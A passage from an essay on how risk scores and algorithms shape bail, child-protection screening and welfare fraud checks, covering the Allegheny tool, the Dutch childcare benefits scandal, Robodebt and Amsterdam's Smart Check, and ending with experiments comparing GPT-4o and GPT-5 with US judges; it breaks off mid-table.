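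Hanson may be one of that skilled minority, which would explain much of the difference between the two studies. A weaker score in Dane County could also explain it. Either way, letting judges override the score can help in one courtroom and do harm in another, and a court can't tell which without measuring how well its own judges decide. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled judges and, where that fails, limiting the discretion of the least skilled.

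Some overrides that raise the risk of misconduct may be deliberate. Stevenson and Doleac (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the score rated as high risk. A judge who is lenient because they think youth reduces blame has not made a forecasting error. This justification is weaker in the bail hearings that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there allows judges to consider a defendant's characteristics only as far as they bear on the risk of misconduct.

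Judges may also stop responding to a score over time. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that introducing a score in a large Texas county increased release without money bail by 6.5% and reduced detention by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. Results in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, were more encouraging. Arnold Ventures, which paid for the PSA's development, reports in *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release* that use of money bail fell after the county adopted the PSA, with no increase in missed court dates or new crime. But the county changed other policies and trained its judges at the same time, so the score may not have caused these results.

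### Race and risk scores

Judges without a score can treat Black and white defendants differently. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from the unequal effect of judges' decisions rather than from differences in the risk of misconduct. Supporters hope a common score will narrow such gaps, but critics worry it will repeat them because it relies on records of past arrests and convictions.

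The argument became prominent through COMPAS, a different risk score that courts used in Broward County, Florida. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS had a similar overall error rate for Black and white defendants. But the analysis also found that, among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants.

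A score can produce unequal false positive rates even if it corresponds to the same risk in every group. Suppose that half of all people with a high score and a tenth of those with a low score are arrested again, whatever their race. In group A, 500 of 1,000 people have high scores, and in group B, 200 of 1,000 do. Among people who are not arrested again, 250 of 700 (36%) in group A and 100 of 820 (12%) in group B have high scores. Using a higher cut-off for group A would reduce the difference, but people with the same forecast risk would then be treated differently. Choosing between these kinds of fairness is a value judgment. The forecast may also be unfair, since police will make more arrests for the same behaviour in a group they watch more closely.

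Studies of the PSA are more reassuring than the COMPAS analysis. In a Fulton County study summarised by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, researchers found no evidence that the PSA worsened bias in prediction by race or sex. *Public safety assessment* (2020), a study of 164,597 Kentucky cases, found that race affected how well the score predicted missed court dates but concluded that this did not lead to disparate impact.

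A fair score can still lead to unfair decisions if judges override it unequally. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) studied Kentucky judges who had to consider a recommendation to release people at low or moderate risk without money bail. Among defendants at moderate risk, judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* reports that New York judges were also more likely to ignore recommendations to release Black defendants.

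Concern about racial disparities helped prompt the reforms in Dane County, but the score did not measurably change those disparities. Imai and colleagues found signs in the early data that it widened an existing gap between men and women. The commissioner appeared to become more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men rated as risky, even though the PSA does not take sex into account. This result is tentative because only about a fifth of the defendants were women.

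## Child-protection calls in Allegheny County: staff who overrule the score

Angelova and colleagues found that few judges improved bail decisions by overriding the algorithm, and that those who did made better use of information it lacked. The staff who screen child-protection calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have such information in nearly every case, because they know what the caller alleged, while their software calculates a risk score from county records.

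A call screener takes the report, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to send an investigator. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation for some reports, including those of bodily injury and sexual abuse, but staff have discretion over the rest. They must judge what is happening in the home and whether it is serious enough to justify intruding on the family. A needless investigation (a false positive) can traumatize parents and children, and a missed one (a false negative) can leave a child in danger.

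### What the score predicts

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Before then, screeners had access to hundreds of pieces of information about each family but could not use them efficiently. They were investigating almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissing a quarter of the highest-risk ones, according to the county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

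The tool's developers analysed nearly 77,000 earlier reports to find which recorded facts predicted that a judge would order a child removed from home within two years. The score runs from 1 to 20, and staff see the highest score of any child in the report. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and staff saw the higher of the two scores. The county later dropped that prediction because people may report a family again for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect.

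In the tool's first version, a removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which staff could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. Under the rules that Allegheny County DHS described in 2024, the default is to investigate if the score is 18 to 20 and any child in the household is under 16, and not to investigate if the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The tool therefore only advises staff in the middle of the range, but comes closer to deciding at the extremes. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot influence their conclusions about a family.

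### When some of the scores were wrong

For more than a year after the launch, some of the displayed scores were wrong because a technical fault made some database searches return zero for families who had a relevant record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. A trial could not ethically have produced this evidence, because it would have meant deliberately showing staff wrong scores in real cases.

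Staff responded to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but among families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But they did not just follow the score they saw. When staff saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. When they saw a mandatory flag, they investigated 66% of families overall but 57% of those who should not have been flagged.

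Staff rejected 43% of false flags, only modestly more than the roughly one-third of all flags they rejected. They were much better at catching scores that were too low. Some evidence that they were right about those families comes from investigators, who had not seen the scores. Among families that staff decided to investigate after seeing a score of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to 15% of the rest. There is no such check on the families that staff decided not to investigate.

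Besides the score, staff had the caller's account and access to the records from which the software should have taken its data, so a screener could find an earlier case that the software had counted as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The order of work may have helped too. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that screeners gathered the information and made a recommendation before they ran the tool.

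Staff may not have realised that the software was faulty. Someone who judges a family on the call and the records will tend to agree more with the correct score than with the faulty one, because the correct score reflects the real records. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the display did not include the underlying data. Showing it might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged staff from checking the originals. Most of the errors were also small, and even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a family.

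### The racial gap

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had relied on the score alone and investigated every child who scored 15 or more, which the tool labels high risk. They first reported a gap in investigation rates between Black and white children of 20 percentage points for the score alone and 9 points for staff who used it. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in their *Extended Analysis*. The table shows what share of children in discretionary reports each approach would send for investigation.

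| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, mandatory flags only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The score alone would have produced a much wider gap than staff did, and the number of investigations does not explain the difference. A cut-off of 15 would have led to more investigations than staff ordered. But investigating only the children with mandatory flags would have led to far fewer, and the gap would still have been wider than it was with staff deciding.

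The racial gap was almost the same before the tool as it was under joint decisions, so staff seem mainly to have stopped the score from widening it. Allegheny County DHS cites a more favourable study by Rittenhouse and two of the tool's developers, which found that the gap among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. Both findings could be true, because Black children get high scores more often. Investigating more high-scoring families can therefore widen the overall gap even while staff treat families with the same score more equally.

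A narrower gap is not automatically fairer, because children in one group may need help more often. Evidence on accuracy might help here, but the result reversed when the analysis was corrected. The score alone was originally 4.5 points more accurate than staff who used it, and after the correction it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

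In 2021 the researchers also observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors, who mostly explained their overrides by citing facts the score left out or misjudged. When a family with a long record of using public services scored a 20, one screener had expected a high score but still wanted no investigation because the child was already in custody. Another wanted to override a low-risk default because a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine and someone had reported the same thing before. In a GroupLens article on the study (2022), a worker dismissed a prison record from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's present situation.

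Black families appear more often in public records, so staff who discount old records will narrow the gap even without trying to. One supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome". But five screeners said they did allow for racial bias in whom people report. The interviews took place three years after the last decisions in the data, so these explanations are plausible but unproven.

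### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies cannot show whether children were safer because staff had a score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this with a similar tool in a Colorado county, which Allegheny County DHS identifies as Larimer County. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children to have a score available or not. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided together. The score used past records, most of which workers could look up themselves, to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. It did not use information from the new allegation.

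The researchers then examined hospital records starting 30 days after the decision. Admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, at about 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 71 fewer admissions per 1,000 to 3 more, so the fall could be due to chance. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them.

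The effects on disparities are less certain. Differences in the harm index by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to a software problem. When teams didn't have the score, they investigated Black children with below-median risk about 60 percentage points more often than other children at similar risk, but the rates were comparable when they had it. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

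Teams with the score did not investigate more children overall, or high-scoring children more often, than teams without it. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did not. Children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also had somewhat less harm afterwards, though this difference was only marginally significant.

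Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising a family's history, which let workers focus more on the new allegation and what had changed since earlier reports. Teams with the score mentioned siblings, custody and the timing of events slightly more often in their notes. The benefit came mostly in complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. This fits the explanation, but the researchers cannot rule out that any reminder to consider the family's history would have worked just as well.

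The researchers also conclude that workers with the score would outperform the score alone. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that access to the score helped. No children were assigned to a group in which the score alone decided, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have performed, using assumptions that favoured it. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, children did better when workers used the score than when the score decided alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence against automation was stronger on equality, since relying on the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers investigated without the score.

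### Removal, poverty and the right to reply

Critics of the Allegheny tool object that it predicts what the agency and courts will do, not whether a child is being abused. Some children enter foster care because of conflict with their parents, and some abused children never enter it. A screener also told Cheng and colleagues that the agency's involvement raises the chance of removal, because only the agency can remove a child. If past staff were too quick to remove children from certain families, a model trained on their decisions will rate similar families as risky.

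Allegheny County DHS's webpage, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of harm, which obscures this distinction. But the score contains some information about harm. Cheng and colleagues cite research by the tool's developers that found children with higher scores had more hospital visits for injuries, and Grimon and Mills found a similar pattern in Colorado.

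Poor families are also more visible in the data, because a parent who uses a public clinic leaves a county record and one who pays a private therapist may not. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks wrote that "the model confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting" (quoted in a Pittsburgh Post-Gazette opinion piece, 2018). *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises an American Civil Liberties Union analysis that found higher scores for households with disabled residents.

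The county replied that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without benefits. It also stopped using public assistance as a predictor in 2018. That answers part of the objection, but a supervisor pointed out to Cheng and colleagues that other records associated with poverty, such as public mental health care records, can still raise the score.

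Critics add that parents cannot contest the score, since staff use it before an investigator contacts the family. Even the staff may be unable to explain it. Allegheny County DHS cites interviews with screeners who did not know what data the tool used or how it weighted them. The county mainly replies that people make every decision and that the score is not used after they decide to investigate. Parents can therefore answer the allegation without the score counting against them, but only once the investigation has begun.

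The county also commissioned an ethical review, which approved the tool largely because it was more accurate than earlier methods. That argument looks weaker now that the comparison with staff has turned out to depend so heavily on the data. In October 2026, the county's website still described the tool as in use.

### When staff know something the score does not

Screeners have good reason to override the score when they have information it leaves out. Suppose 100 families have the same score, and 30 of them need an investigation. Going by the score alone, the county must either investigate all 100 families, 70 of them needlessly, or investigate none and miss the 30. Suppose also that the call is alarming for 24 of the 30 families who need an investigation and 14 of the 70 who do not. A screener who investigates only after an alarming call misses 6 families and investigates 14 needlessly,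 making 20 mistakes in all. But a screener who overrides a low score because of old reports that the score already reflects is counting the same evidence twice.

Extra information is not enough to make people better than an algorithm. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues also had it and still made worse decisions than the algorithm. In Allegheny County, staff could check the original records, had practice reading them, usually formed a view before seeing the score, and could consult colleagues about doubtful cases. They also had the authority to disagree with the score, whereas in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal a flawed system went largely uncorrected.

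Other agencies can copy much of this by keeping the original records open to staff, asking for a recommendation before showing the score, and making overrides easy. Grimon and Mills suggest deliberately limiting the data a tool uses so that staff keep an advantage over it. Leaving data out could make the score less accurate, though, and the advantage would shrink if developers later added the text of the call.

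Screeners hired since 2016 have never done the job without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether they would catch faulty scores as well as their predecessors did. Screeners can also hesitate to use their authority to overrule the score. Some in Allegheny told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

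Staff can also resist bad scores by paying little attention to any of them. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams had access to a similar tool for some of the reports. They found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Workers ignored middling scores and explained away those they disagreed with, often on the grounds that the tool relied so much on the past. The scores could still have directed workers' attention in ways the transcripts don't show, as Grimon and Mills believe happened in their trial. But Eiermann and colleagues argue that discounting scores this way limits how much such a tool can achieve.

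An agency therefore needs to know whether its overrides help. Allegheny County DHS said in 2024 that it planned to give screeners feedback on which kinds of override improve or weaken their performance. Its records are a poor basis for that feedback because they contain little about children whom nobody visited. Linking decisions to hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did, would show some of the harm that staff missed.

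## Childcare benefits in the Netherlands: a flawed system trusted

Screeners in Allegheny County could compare a score with a family's records, which helped them resist wrong scores, but Dutch officials who checked claims for childcare benefit never saw a score. Between 2013 and 2019, a risk model picked claims for them to examine. During the same period, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and many had to repay far more than they could afford. Much of the harm came from a harsh law and from crude rules that needed no machine learning. The algorithm, which people often blame for the scandal, also treated foreigners worse.

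### How the tax authority picked claims

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for high earners to as much as 96% for those on low incomes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the state pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so some parents always have to pay money back. Politicians began to demand tougher checks around 2011. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

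*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter to parliament, describes how the risk model worked. Staff built the model from past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Every month, before the payments went out, the model compared new and changed claims with those examples, using indicators such as income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance from home to the childcare. Claims that resembled the incorrect examples scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0. The average score was 0.05. Officials then checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

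One indicator was whether the parent had Dutch citizenship. Not having it raised the score, though never enough by itself to get a claim selected. The ministry says the indicator was included because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in staff's experience, parents without Dutch nationality made more mistakes on the forms. Staff removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

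News reports often describe this as discrimination against dual nationals. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax authority still had more than 1.4 million people on record as dual nationals in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of getting the benefit. The investigation by the data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found that the tax authority had no right to keep those records, but that the risk model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch.

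The official who received a claim knew neither its score nor why it had been selected. He checked the claim against the legal requirements and, if something looked wrong, asked the parent for documents. Meanwhile, a new claimant got no money, usually for a month but sometimes for several. According to the ministry, parents already receiving the benefit kept their old amount and waited only for the increase they had requested, so Amnesty International's description of selection as a suspension of benefits is too broad. If a parent did not send the documents, or the tax authority failed to file them properly, the official would wrongly reduce the benefit. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer.

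### What the law did to a small mistake

The checks did so much damage because officials who found a mistake could stop the benefit and reclaim it. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a later letter, confirms that they could do this if some information was missing or if the parent had failed to pay a small part of her own share. *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), notes that the law also required the tax authority to recover the full sum it was owed, with no power to reduce it.

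Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000. The state pays €9,600 and the parent owes €400, but she pays only €300. Under a proportionate rule, she would repay 96% of the missing €100, which is €96. The all-or-nothing rule makes her repay the full €9,600, a hundred times as much. The poorest parents faced the largest debts because they had received the largest benefits.

A second rule made the debts harder to repay. Parents could normally ask for a payment plan based on what they could afford, but not if the tax authority had labelled them as acting with "intent or gross negligence". The authority was supposed to prove this in each case, but between 2012 and 2019 it automatically labelled people whose debts exceeded a set amount, which Amnesty International puts at €3,000. The Institute reports that 25,000 to 35,000 people were labelled in those years and that, judging by a later sample, about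 94% of the labels were wrong. Those with the label had to repay everything within 24 months. Some families lost their homes, and some parents became ill or divorced.

We can separate the model's contribution from the law's with invented numbers. Suppose officials check 1,000 claims and every mistake they find is like the one above. They find 50 mistakes if the claims are chosen at random and 200 if the model chooses them.

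| | Proportionate recovery | All-or-nothing recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | €4,800 | €480,000 |
| Selection by the model | €19,200 | €1,920,000 |

Here the model multiplies the total debt by four and the law multiplies it by a hundred. With a milder law, a model that found mistakes early might have helped parents by stopping overpayments before they grew. The director of the benefits office told investigators that this was the model's purpose, but in that system the checks themselves regularly created large debts.

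### Who was selected

The model did more direct harm by selecting the people this law would affect. Between 2014 and 2019, about 79,000 people had a claim checked by hand after the model selected it. This figure seems to include rent benefit as well as childcare benefit. People who were single, poor or not Dutch were overrepresented among them.

The Institute compared parents of foreign descent, meaning those who had a foreign nationality or had arrived in the country fairly recently, with all other recipients. College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?* presents the results as how many times more often the first group was affected, but an English account on the website of Equinet, a network of equality bodies, makes clear that the figures are odds ratios.

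| | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selected by a simple rule for high benefits | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Selected in fraud investigations led by staff | 16.10 | Programme ended |
| Labelled "intent or gross negligence" | 6.99 | 5.08 |

If the model selected 1% of parents of Dutch descent, an odds ratio of 8.39 would mean it selected about 7.8% of parents of foreign descent. These figures do not show how much of the gap the citizenship indicator caused, partly because the Institute did not adjust for income. The ministry attributes part of the pattern to people on low incomes getting the highest benefits, but accepts that the model may have been biased.

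The route run by people was the most unequal. Fraud investigators searched their databases by nationality, and in one case a warning about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led them to look into all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. This weakens the claim that officials working without the model would have been fairer. However, the human and model routes were not fully separate. The ministry first told parliament that these investigations had not used the model, then admitted in 2022 that a team involved in starting them had received the model's risk scores.

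The model could also have reinforced its own mistakes. Staff retrained it partly on claims it had selected itself. If officials look mainly at poor single parents, they will find most of the incorrect claims there, and the model will learn to associate poor single parents with incorrect claims. Staff added some randomly selected claims over the years, which should have limited this effect. But the training examples also depended on what officials counted as incorrect, and officials applied the law very strictly.

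### When everyone gets the same mistake

The consistency that supporters of formulas value became part of the problem in the Netherlands. When one official misunderstands a rule, the error affects only his own cases, but an error in a shared system affects every case of the same kind.

Suppose 100 officials each decide 1,000 claims a year, and 2% of claims lack a signature that the law allows parents to add later. An official who misreads the law and rejects these claims makes 20 wrong decisions a year. If the same mistake is built into software that all the officials use, it leads to 2,000.

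That comparison makes the software look a little worse than it should, because several officials may make the same mistake. Suppose each has a 5% chance of misreading the rule, independently of the others. On average, five of them will, and they will make 100 bad decisions in total. If the software also has a 5% chance of containing the error, the average is again 100, or 5% of 2,000. But with separate officials the total will almost never exceed 300, while with shared software it is usually zero and occasionally 2,000. In this example, consistency makes a disaster possible without increasing the expected number of errors.

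A shared system also makes an error harder to notice. If five officials reject claims that the other 95 accept, a parent can point to a neighbour who got a different answer, and a colleague who handles the appeal will probably correct the decision. When everyone gets the same wrong answer, it looks like policy. But one correction to a shared system can fix every future case, so looking for the error early can prevent many wrong decisions.

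The best Dutch example is the automatic label, not the learning model. If 94% of the labels were wrong, a single rule about the size of people's debt unfairly labelled between 23,500 and 32,900 people. The strict reading of the law worked the same way without software, because officials across the country applied it until the highest administrative court began to restrain them in 2019.

### What kind of trust failed

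There is little evidence that officials showed automation bias by deferring to the model about individual families. They could not see the score, and the ministry insists that they, not the model, always decided whether a parent was entitled to the benefit. Knowing that the software had selected a claim may have made them suspicious, but nobody seems to have measured this. Hiding the score can be a sensible precaution, as it is with investigators in Allegheny County. But in the Netherlands it meant that the people who knew the claims best could not tell when the model was selecting claims for bad reasons.

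The people who wrongly trusted the system were mainly managers. The ministry concedes that they evaluated the model's technical performance and the money it brought in, but did not think enough about its purpose or its overall results until late 2019. Amnesty International adds that the fraud checks had to recover enough money to cover their own costs, which gave the tax authority a reason not to ask whether the accusations were true.

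Outsiders who asked questions received poor information. A deputy ombudsman questioned the citizenship indicator in 2013. When the data-protection authority inquired in 2017, the tax authority replied that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. The director of the benefits office acknowledged in 2019 that its answers had been wrong or incomplete.

### Findings, fines and compensation

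In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. The committee criticised the harsh way the state had enforced the law as well as the algorithm.

The Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, as were searches by nationality in fraud investigations. Nationality can matter to a claim, because it helps determine whether a foreigner is living in the country lawfully, but the model considered only whether a parent was Dutch. The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). A second fine, of €3.7 million, was for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law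 with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). The Institute puts the number of people on that list at almost 250,000.

About 69,500 parents had asked for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023. In answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, the government reports that it had finished nearly all the main assessments by the end of 2025 and had paid out more than €1.7 billion. About 60% of the parents it recognised as victims received the minimum of €30,000 and the rest more, with an average of about €40,400. The government aims to compensate every parent financially by the end of 2027, according to a letter on the website of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The latest dispute is about whether some parents have received too much, and Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) responds to questions about this.

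The tax authority still uses many algorithms, and regulators still have doubts about them. The campaign group Bits of Freedom writes in *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) that the data-protection authority found half of the algorithms it examined to be unsubstantiated and discriminatory. The tax authority calls that reading exaggerated, because the regulator's letter raised questions and doubts without ruling that the algorithms were illegal.

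### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage between 2015 and 2019 with a calculation simple enough to do by hand. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed she had earned that amount every fortnight. If she had reported less while on benefits, the government told her she owed money unless she could prove otherwise.

A woman might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then lose her job and correctly report no income for the next 13 fortnights. The calculation assigns her an income of A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, so she is charged a debt for benefits she was entitled to. The method is accurate for people with steady earnings but wrong for many who move in and out of work, and they are the people likely to need benefits for part of a year. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000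 people.

A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Before the scheme began, government lawyers had warned that averaging income in this way had no proper basis in law, but the cabinet approved it without learning of that advice. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. It also criticised senior officials and, in a sealed chapter, referred several people for possible civil or criminal proceedings.

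These findings are evidence against the idea that automation necessarily creates a responsibility gap, because investigators could identify who had received the warnings and what they did next. Holding those people to account was harder. The cabinet resigned as a whole, and prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

### Amsterdam tries to do better

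Amsterdam responded to these scandals by trying to build a fair system and test it in public, rather than keeping software away from benefit claims altogether. Its model, Smart Check, identified which applications for social assistance were worth investigating. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's official register of algorithms, the model used 15 pieces of data, the city documented all of them, and an employee checked each result. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that the data included addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims. The model did not use nationality.

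Although the model did not use nationality, early tests showed that it wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, probably because other data partly revealed their background. The developers reduced the gap by giving some past cases more weight in training and others less. When the city tried the model on real applications from April to July 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than the city's caseworkers at picking out applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam abandoned the project later that year.

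Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025), in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, treat the failure as a sign that fair algorithms are hard to develop. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights campaigner who had advised the city informally for almost two years, objected in principle to scoring everyone who applied for assistance. Many benefit recipients might agree with him. In research described by the Max Planck Society, they distrusted AI in welfare decisions, and the offer of a right to appeal increased their trust only slightly.

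Supporters of such systems can reply that Amsterdam discovered the problem in about three months, whereas the tax authority used its model for more than six years. The city found it that quickly because it had decided in advance to compare the model with its caseworkers and to measure who was wrongly flagged. The result is a good reason to reject that version of Smart Check, but it does not show that the caseworkers were fair. A city that goes back to human judgment would need to test its caseworkers for the same biases.

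## Judges and a language model given the same cases

Dutch officials did much of their damage by strictly applying a harsh law as they read it, and a machine that made them follow that reading more closely would not have helped the parents. But strict application can also protect people, because a judge who bends rules may do so only for defendants he likes. Whether a machine can reduce normative error therefore depends partly on whether departing from a rule is a mistake.

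Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, gave language models the same written cases that US federal judges had decided in earlier experiments. The main question in these cases was what the law required, whereas bail judges who are given a risk score have to forecast what a defendant will do.

### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 federal judges an appeal based on a real one from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding and abetting war crimes because he supported an army that attacked civilians. The main question on appeal was whether prosecutors also had to prove that he had specifically directed his support towards the crimes.

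The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier decision holding that such proof was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and the others received one holding that it was necessary, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or one who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The researchers considered the difference between the defendants legally irrelevant.

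Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and first posted their results in January 2025. They ran the model 25 times on each of the four versions. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it, so it worked from its own summaries of them. They also compared the model with 91 law students from a later study by Spamann and Klöhn. The differences they report between the groups imply these rates of upholding the conviction.

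| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Remorseful | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unremorseful | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Remorseful | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unremorseful | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges were significantly harder on the unremorseful defendant, and the precedent had no detectable effect on them. GPT-4o, by contrast, upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76% when it did not, and the defendant's character made no significant difference.

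GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that it should have reversed under the precedent. Posner and Saran suspect that it tended to uphold whatever the lower court had decided. The precedent affected the law students' decisions more than GPT-4o's. The judges' figures are also uncertain, because each is based on only about eight judges.

We also can't assume the judges were mistaken when they departed from the precedent. It was persuasive rather than binding, so they were free to reject it. Posner and Saran add that a judge might treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's intent, which would make it legally relevant after all.

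The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work and dismissed it. The precedent also stopped affecting its decisions. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it answered that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction in every version of the case.

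### A car accident between two states

War-crimes appeals are unusual work for a US judge, so the second experiment used a routine problem. In the original study, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A woman had suffered severe injuries while her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

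Half the versions placed the case in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The other half placed it in South Dakota, where judges use a looser standard and choose whichever state's connection to the dispute is the "most significant". A judge needs only one fact to apply the rule but must weigh several to apply the standard. The experimenters took the standard to favor the state where the driver and passenger both lived at the time. In every version, the accident happened in one of the two states and both people lived in the other, so the rule and the standard required opposite answers. The experimenters also varied whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic.

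The experimenters fixed an answer in advance and counted any other answer as an error. By that definition, the judges were right 52% of the time, little better than a coin toss. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same materials 200 times, and it was right every time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party.

Some of the eight versions had more judges than others, and giving each version equal weight raises the judges' score to 61%. The next table uses this weighting and combines the versions with a sympathetic driver and those with a sympathetic passenger.

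| | Judges correct when the law required the cap | Judges correct when it required full damages | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | 67% | 88% | 100% |
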